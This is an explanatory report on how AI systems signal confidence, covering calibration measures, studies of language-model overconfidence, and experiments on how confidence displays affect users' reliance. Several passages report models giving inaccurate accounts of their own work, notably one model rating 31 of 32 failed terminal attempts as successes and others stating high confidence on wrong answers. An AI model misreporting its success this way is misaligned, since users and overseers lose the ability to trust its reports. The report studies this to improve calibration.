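# How AI systems communicate confidence and uncertainty, and how this changes users' reliance

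## Confidence, calibration, trust and reliance

Many AI systems indicate how likely an answer is to be right, using a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", a cautious phrase, a list of possible answers or a highlight over doubtful words. Designers add these signals to help users decide whether to check an answer that matters before acting on it. Suppose a person with weak kidneys asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. They can take the dose it gives, or first read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. Checking takes time, and someone who checks every answer gains little from the chatbot. A useful signal would let the person check only the doubtful doses.

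*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, a trade-press article in Fierce Healthcare, reports from the same poll that about 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not go on to consult a doctor or another professional.

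Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots in October 2024 about adjusting doses for kidney function, using the medication lists of 100 elderly hospital patients. For three of the four, the quality of the answers fell as the patients' kidney function fell, so the advice tended to be worst where a correct adjustment mattered most. Answers to the same questions eight days later were of about the same quality. Newer models have since replaced those chatbots, so the scores don't show how well today's products perform. Still, it is most important for a confidence signal to flag errors like these, which are concentrated in the hard cases and persist when the question is repeated.

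### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number or label that indicates how likely an AI's answer is to be right. Researchers judge these scores on calibration and discrimination, and a score can have one without the other.

Calibration is the match, over many answers, between confidence and the share that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. In symbols, for every value of $p$,

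$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The usual failure is overconfidence, where average confidence is higher than the share of right answers. Guo and colleagues found it in the image classifiers of their day, and language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) often show it too. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so one wrong answer given with 80% confidence does not prove that the 80% was mistaken.

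Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A system that gave 30% confidence to every right answer and 20% to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly, even though it would be poorly calibrated.

Three measures recur in nearly all the research. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

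$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, an ECE of 0.2 may come from confidence that is too high or too low. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the bins, since errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out.

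The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is $q$ and the system reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

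AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The name comes from a plot that nobody needs in order to understand the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. For $R$ right answers and $E$ wrong ones, with $W$ winning pairs and $T$ tied pairs,

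$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{R \times E}.$$

A value of 0.5 is a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

### A hundred answers from three systems

Take three imaginary systems that answer the same 100 dosing questions. Each gets 70 right, and they differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence shown | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on the other 40 | 99% on 60 answers, 80% on the other 40 |
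| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 54 of the 60, 16 of the 40 | 54 of the 60, 16 of the 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Right after the user checks and corrects 40 | about 82 | 94 | 94, if the user checks the lowest figures |

System A is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of its answers are right and it gives each one 70% confidence, but these identical scores don't help a user choose which answers to check. A user with time to look up 40 doses must pick them at random, and will find about 12 of the 30 errors and end with about 82 right answers. With System B, the same user checks the 40 answers marked 40%, finds the 24 errors among them and ends with 94 right answers. Both totals assume that a check always finds and fixes the error, which is optimistic. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) calls this a key limitation of ECE,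 because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Pairing each of B's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 40%, which counts as a win. In another 708, both answers have the same confidence, which counts as half a win, adding 354. B's AUROC is therefore 1,650 / 2,100, or 0.79.

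System C ranks the answers just as B does, so its AUROC is the same, but its confidence figures are far too high. They exceed its accuracy by 9 points on the first 60 answers and by 40 points on the rest, for a weighted average gap of 0.21. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also warns of this case, where AUROC stays high while ECE or the Brier score is poor.

The harm from System C's inflated figures depends on how people use them. They do no harm to someone who checks the 40 lowest-rated answers. Another user might check any dose with more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which is sensible if missing a wrong dose is about four times as bad as having to do a check. That user checks 40 answers from System B and all 100 from System A, but none from System C, because even its lower figure is 80%, and so misses all 30 of C's errors. A ranking is therefore enough for a user with a fixed amount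 of time, but a user who weighs risk against effort needs accurate percentages.

A study that reported only Brier scores would rate A and C as about equally good, although the two systems fail in opposite ways. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty part depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three systems. The resolution part lowers the scores of B and C by 0.06 because both systems separate good answers from bad. Miscalibration then raises C's score by about 0.07, which cancels that gain and leaves it at 0.22.

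C is also much easier to repair. Using past answers marked right or wrong, an engineer can replace each confidence figure with the percentage of answers with that figure that were right. Guo and colleagues describe this method, called histogram binning. It changes C's 99% to 90% and its 80% to 40%, which are B's figures, but leaves A's 70% unchanged. The repair depends on new questions resembling the old ones. A correction fitted to simple prescriptions may not hold for a patient on fifteen drugs.

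### Where a language model's confidence figure comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty into three families, based on token probabilities, confidence the model writes out, and agreement among repeated answers. These methods go wrong in different ways, but a percentage on a screen looks the same whichever one produced it.

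A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For multiple-choice questions, these probabilities can be converted into a confidence score. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to one and use the largest as the score. If the letters have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the confidence in option A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This method had the best calibration of those they compared across 23 open models.

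Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, so a low figure may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. Longer answers also tend to get lower figures, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. Averaging the probabilities instead removes the length problem but can hide doubt about a crucial word. If nineteen routine words have probabilities of 0.99 and the one digit that gives a medicine dose has 0.40, the average is still 0.96. When Terranova and colleagues took the multiple-choice options away from a group of mid-sized models, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, which makes it nearly worthless as a percentage. Outside developers also cannot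 get these probabilities from many of the leading commercial models.

Stated confidence avoids the access problem, because the developer only has to ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer. The model generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text. Terranova and colleagues noticed that the percentages tend to be multiples of five. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence figure, which moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. An interface that flagged every answer below 80% would therefore flag a different set after an edit to a prompt that the user never sees. Stated confidence was still usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other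 on 99 trivia questions. These values are rough, because the models gave only nine and eight wrong answers respectively.

The last family relies on repetition. The developer puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence, so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this by testing whether each of two answers implies the other, and then measured how widely the answers scattered across the groups. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Over 30 combinations of task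 and model, grouping by meaning had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for the same calculation on raw wording. The models date from 2023, but the reason for the gain applies to any model that can word the same answer in different ways.

Agreement between repeated answers cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect consistent mistakes learned from training data. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three repeat answers agreed with the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The answers from the dosing chatbots of 2024 scored much the same a week later, which suggests that a worried patient who asks again may learn very little.

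Since stated confidence and agreement fail on partly different questions, combining them can help. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In mathematics, stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two runs reached 0.84, better than stated confidence alone over eight runs. Each run takes as much computing as a full answer, which is an obstacle for a free chatbot. The benefit may also not extend to every model, since Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar average on their two models.

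### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for describing how users respond to a system's stated confidence comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances determine how much of that intention turns into action. They conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

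Users' reliance on a chatbot doesn't always match their trust in it. A user who trusts a chatbot's advice about a dose may still call the pharmacist, because the number is on the box and the call takes a minute. Another may take the dose despite having little trust in the chatbot, because they have no alternative. The second case is plausible, since 19% of people in KFF's polling who used AI tools for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Lee and See list other factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability.

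Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, though some try to estimate it from body signals. They measure reliance by observing what users do, and to judge whether it is appropriate, they must also know whether the AI was right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

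Lee and See also ask how well trust fits the system, in terms that parallel those for confidence scores. Trust can be too high or too low overall. It can also have poor resolution, meaning that it barely changes when the system's ability changes a great deal. Suppose a patient has the same moderate trust in a chatbot's answers on headache tablets and on kidney dosing. As with System A's confidence, that trust is about right on average but doesn't show which answers to check. Raising or lowering it across the board would not help, because it needs to vary from one answer to the next. This is the case for attaching a confidence score to each answer instead of putting one general warning at the foot of the page.

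### How advice experiments work

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments with what psychologists call a judge-advisor design. The participant is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor. In the common two-step version, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice with or without a confidence signal, and then gives a final answer. The researcher knows every correct answer and arranges for some of the advice to be wrong.

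Villavicencio and colleagues recently used a one-step variant, randomly assigning 192 people to see either no uncertainty information or one of three kinds. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI responses, which the researchers had generated beforehand so that everyone saw the same text. Four of the responses were right and four were wrong. Participants could also open links or search the web before answering, so the researchers could record verification, meaning a check against a source other than the AI, separately from agreement.

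Agreement is the easiest thing to count in such a study and the easiest to misread. Imagine two participants who each agree with the AI on four of the eight questions. One has followed the four right answers and rejected the four wrong ones. The other has done the reverse. Their agreement rate is 50% in both cases, though one relied on the AI perfectly and the other could hardly have done worse. In general, if the AI is right on a share $a$ of the questions,

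$$\text{agreement} = a \times F_{\text{right}} + (1 - a) \times F_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $F_{\text{right}}$ is how often people follow right advice and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ how often they follow wrong advice. A confidence display that raises agreement may have raised the first rate, which is good, or the second, which is bad, and the total cannot show which. The researcher has to report both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and make the same objection to agreement rates and to counts of how often people switch to the AI's answer. They also found more studies that measured overreliance (13) than underreliance (8), a lopsided record, because a warning that makes people reject everything would look like a success on the first measure alone.

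Splitting results by whether the AI was correct doesn't show whether it changed a participant's answer. A participant whose final answer matches a correct AI may have known it all along. The two-step version addresses this by recording an initial answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a pair of measures, in use since 2023, that include only the questions where the person was initially right and the AI wrong, or the reverse. One is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's right answer. The other is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Asking for an initial answer makes the task less realistic, since hardly anyone writes down their own guess at a dose before asking a chatbot.

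A confidence signal that improves accuracy in an experiment can reduce it in a product where less of the advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has two possible answers and that people without the signal follow right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With the signal, the rates fall to 90% and 40%. If half the advice is wrong, as in many experiments, final accuracy rises from 67.5% to 75%. If only a tenth is wrong, accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87%, because people reject more right advice than before and most of the advice is right. The signal may still be worth having if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as when a wrong medicine dose is the alternative to a needless call to the pharmacist.

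The participants and systems in these studies also differ from those in real use. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers on tasks outside their experience, and 7 studies used a simulated AI. Most measured single encounters, and a session of eight questions cannot reproduce the history, good or bad, that a patient has with a chatbot after a year of asking it about the same tablets.

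## How well AI models predict whether they will be right

Research mathematics offers a demanding test of a model's confidence, because an open problem has no published answer for the model to repeat.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They wanted conjectures that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be obscure and half moderately well known. The model listed 100 on 12 August 2026. It estimated its chance of settling each one and worked on them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself that reviewed claimed solutions.

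An audit removed thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that it had found while compiling the list. The other five had faulty wording. In two of those, the researchers had left out a condition, so the model's answer was correct for the problem as written but did not settle the intended conjecture.

### Nine solutions against a forecast of 54

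The probabilities on the remaining 87 problems add up to 53.67, so a calibrated model would have settled about 54 of them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine, a success rate of 10% against an average forecast of 62%. Khaitan and colleagues formalised all nine solutions in Lean, a program that checks proofs, although some of the formal proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain. The model's Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% on every problem, or the roughly 0.09 by forecasting 10%.

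| Forecast | Problems | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts could have picked the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, which included four of the nine successes. Seventeen problems drawn at random would have included fewer than two on average. But the forecasts for those 17 add up to 13.5 expected successes, more than three times the actual number.

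The ranking result is fragile. The nine successes represent about six separate ideas, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Eight came from the obscure half of the list. The only success in the better-known half had a forecast of 50%, the lowest the model could give. Khaitan and colleagues also did not ensure that the model spent equal effort on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it rated highly, that alone would have improved the ranking.

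The size of the overconfidence also depends partly on the study's design. The model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts might have been less inflated for problems someone else had chosen. But selection doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. The researchers report that the model repeatedly reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. The problem it rated at 90%, for example, reduced to a set of inequalities that it never managed to prove.

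### Before the task and after the answer

The evidence only partly supports the idea that AI models judge their chance of being right more accurately after answering than before starting. They would be expected to, because a forecast made before a task has to cover both how hard the task is and how well the model will handle it, while confidence stated afterwards can draw on the work already done.

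Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three models descriptions of tasks done by typing commands in a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. They asked each model for its probability of success before it took any action. On a set of 100 tasks, the forecasts of GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, exceeded its success rate by 13 percentage points. The gap was 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, two models small enough to run on a consumer device. On 89 harder tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

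On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. A model can also be worse at judging its finished attempts than at forecasting them. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success, which was a little optimistic, since it succeeded once in 32 attempts. When Suvarna and colleagues then had it judge the finished attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes. GLM-5.2, given the same 32 attempts, picked out the one that worked.

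Models can also predict their success partway through a long task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's confidence is most informative at the last step. Confidence at that step was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the final answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. Right and wrong runs diverged in this way in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's explanation is that a model keeps switching approach, so its early confidence refers to a plan that it later drops.

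Part of the difficulty is deciding what a confidence estimate given midway through a task should measure. Several next steps may be equally acceptable, so there is no clear answer to whether a particular step is right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the target as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Users also want to know this when deciding whether to stop a run. Early estimates could save the most time and money, but they seem to be the least informative.

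Confidence stated after the work seems to predict correctness better in the most recent results. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) gave twelve models raw satellite records and asked 238 questions about changes on the ground, such as whether a lake had shrunk. Each run ended with an answer and a confidence figure. The AUROC of these confidence figures was 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash.

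Some of these models were underconfident. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a confidence below 70% for 37% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. The results exclude runs in which a model declined to answer, which makes GPT-6 Astra look better. On questions about what was on the ground, GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined. The tasks are also quite unlike unsolved mathematics, so we can't attribute the better results to timing alone.

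### Are newer or more accurate models better calibrated?

In ConfidenceBench, a test from July 2026, 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give a probability with each answer (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Bench*). The questions are designed to invite different kinds of error. Some require exact arithmetic, some require picturing moving objects, and others ask for a particular word in a well-known book or a fact that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

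Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The worst was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

The study reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the two leading models' Brier scores were equal to three decimal places. The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards accuracy as well as good confidence figures, so the comparison with a human volunteer is more revealing. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Putting 70.5% on every answer would have scored 0.208, so varying the confidence halved the volunteer's error. The same calculation for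 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives 0.143, which its stated confidence reduced only to 0.103. This suggests the volunteer was better than the model at telling which answers were doubtful, despite getting fewer right.

Newer models were not always better either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, but this may be due more to its small size than its release date, since in every family the larger model of a generation scored better. More computation before answering helped up to a point: GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 on its low reasoning setting to 0.117 on standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 on high. Barkan and colleagues measured how well forecasts made before a task separated successes from failures. They found no general improvement in newer and larger models, although the Claude family did improve.

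Newer systems still state high confidence in many of their wrong answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one model from each of six labs on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In the harder condition, the folder also contained many irrelevant documents. In that condition, models stated a confidence level for 167 wrong answers, and for 120 of these (72%) it was 80 or more out of 100. The table gives these results by model.

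| Model | Wrong answers with a figure | Of these, stated at 80 or more | Share right among answers stated at 90 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 | 24 (92%) | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 23 | 18 (78%) | 89% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 32 | 25 (78%) | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 31 | 22 (71%) | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 23 | 16 (70%) | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 93% |

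The models gave 659 answers a confidence of 80 or more, and 120 of those (18%) were wrong. They gave only 64 answers a lower confidence, and 47 of those (73%) were wrong. An answer with a confidence below 80 was therefore likely to be wrong, but 72% of all wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. Qwen3.8-Max gave confidences below 80 most often. It made as many errors as Muse Spark 1.2 but gave more than half of its wrong answers a confidence below 80.

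The exact share also depends on the grading. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written differently from the answer key. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence of 80 or more falls to about 50%.

Confidence scores from different models are hard to compare even on the same task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a puzzle about authorship. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average confidence of 88 and was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Claude Fable 5 averaged 68 and was slightly more confident when it was right. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62, and its confidence had no detectable relation to which answers were right. Its confidence did vary with the kind of task, since it gave about 98 for most of its answers about financial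 documents.

The available results for the leading models of December 2026 measure accuracy and hallucination rate, not how often a model is right when it says it is 90% confident. On a test of factual knowledge in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of model rankings, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, is third at 8%, which suggests that a low rate does not require much knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra has no published calibration result comparable to the one for GPT-6 Astra.

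### Rescaling, repetition and training

The easiest way to improve a model's confidence figures is to correct them without changing the model, as histogram binning does. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes such methods as learning the correction from answers set aside for the purpose. In the conjecture forecasts, for example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled 3 of the 61 problems that it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 that it rated higher, so a corrected display would show 5% for the first group and 23% for the second. Those percentages come from the same 87 problems, so new problems would be needed to test whether they hold.

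Another common method, temperature scaling, flattens the probabilities that a model gives to the available options. If option $k$ has probability $p_k$, the corrected value is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where the developer picks the constant $T$ that best fits past results. A $T$ above 1 pulls the options closer together. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) needed a $T$ of 16.5 for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, which had an average token probability of 97% on 554 decisions and got 53% of them right. With only two options, that correction would turn 97% into about 55%. It removed the average overconfidence almost entirely and cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. The AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, a difference within the noise.

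Rescaling brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but leaves the ranking of answers mostly unchanged. It can do little for a model that states nearly the same confidence for every answer. When Sánchez gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the relevant documents, it stated confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers and got 83% right. Rescaling based on that result would assign 83% to every answer, which, like System A's constant 70%, would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

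Asking a model the same question several times can add information about whether an individual answer is right, but results are mixed. Del and colleagues found a large gain in mathematics from combining agreement among the repeated answers with the model's stated confidence. On trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that agreement had an AUROC of 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash, well below the AUROC of the same models' stated confidence.

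Repeated attempts can also produce better work if something can recognise a success. Qwen3.5-9B had a 42% success rate on the easier terminal tasks with a single attempt, but with 32 attempts per task it produced at least one working solution for 85% of them. The success rate was only 54% when the model itself chose which attempt to submit, and 65% when GLM-5.2 chose.

Training can change both the level and the ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, study reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. One such method uses the reward

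$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer, so the model earns most by stating the true probability.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this reward cut the ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on eight mathematics benchmarks and raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, which the training had not covered, the ECE fell less, from 0.47 to 0.31. Training that rewarded only right answers gave an ECE of 0.52 on those benchmarks.

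Even after this training, the confidence figures stayed bunched at a few high values. Wang and colleagues trace this to the starting point: before training, fewer than 5% of the model's figures were below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. In their analysis, the push towards a particular confidence value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that value, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward overall. If the model states 30% once in a thousand answers, training barely strengthens that habit, however well it would pay.

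Their remedy is to first train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The examples are spread equally across confidence levels, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers. This lowered the ECE to 0.09 in mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, and raised the AUROC to 0.86 and 0.71, without reducing accuracy. The weaker results outside mathematics matter most for a general chatbot, whose users ask questions that its training data doesn't cover.

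### Deciding what to delegate and what to check

The conjecture forecasts could be used to choose among problems, but not to decide whether to attempt one at all. Suppose that settling a conjecture is worth three times the cost of an attempt, so that an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts were above that threshold for all 87 attempts. However, only the problems it rated at 80–89% had an actual success rate above the threshold, with three successes in eight attempts.

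Letting models decide which tasks to take on doesn't avoid the problem of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but turned out badly because those estimates were too optimistic. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident and chose better after failures earlier in the same session.

A user can set a confidence threshold above which finished answers go unchecked, but it has to suit the model and the kind of work. In the satellite study, GPT-6 Astra gave 45% of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 98.9% of those were right, so a user who left them unchecked would miss about one error in every 90 of them. The same threshold would leave 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers unchecked, and about 15% of those would be wrong. The only way to learn whether a threshold is suitable is to check a sample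 of answers from the same model on similar work, including some given with high confidence.

That record does not protect a model against faulty data. Zhang and colleagues altered one satellite's readings, in most cases by scaling its values by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, while nothing changed on the ground. About half of the conclusions that had been reliably right became wrong. In 226 runs where confidence before and after could be compared, the average fell only from 86% to 79%, and in 100 of those runs confidence did not fall. Comparing the readings with another satellite's from the same period would have exposed every alteration.

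## Confidence scores beside a recommended answer

The simplest confidence display puts a score next to a recommended answer and leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After each of 40 predictions, the workers chose between their own answer and an AI's. Half of the workers could see how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

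The scores helped the workers judge when to trust the AI. At confidence above 80%, those who could see the score chose the AI's prediction more often than those who couldn't. Without a score, workers chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the scores didn't improve the workers' final accuracy.

To see why, consider the cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each such case. Cases where both are right add equally to the AI's accuracy $A$ and the person's accuracy $H$, so

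$$\Pr(\text{AI right, person wrong}) - \Pr(\text{person right, AI wrong}) = A - H.$$

Whichever of the two is more accurate on a group of cases is therefore right in more of their disagreements in that group. The workers got 65% right on their own and the AI got 75%. The AI was more accurate at every confidence level, though by less when its confidence was low. A worker with only the score to go on would therefore have done best by always siding with the AI, even when its confidence was barely above 50%. Low scores marked doubtful cases, but those cases were hard for the workers too. When the AI's confidence was high, relying on it was sensible but rarely changed the outcome, because the worker had usually given the same answer.

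A low confidence score is more useful to someone who has a better way to find the answer. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 low-confidence answers. A person who rejects all 100 and answers alone, getting 50 right, ends up with 10 fewer right answers than the AI, while a person who can look the answers up and get 95 right ends up with 35 more. System B's scores were useful in the dosing example because the user had a better way than guessing to check the doubtful doses.

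Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by training a version of the model without marital status and telling those workers that they had a fact the model lacked. This made no significant difference, perhaps because removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The study had nine workers in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the confidence scores.

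People do not always give a score much weight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

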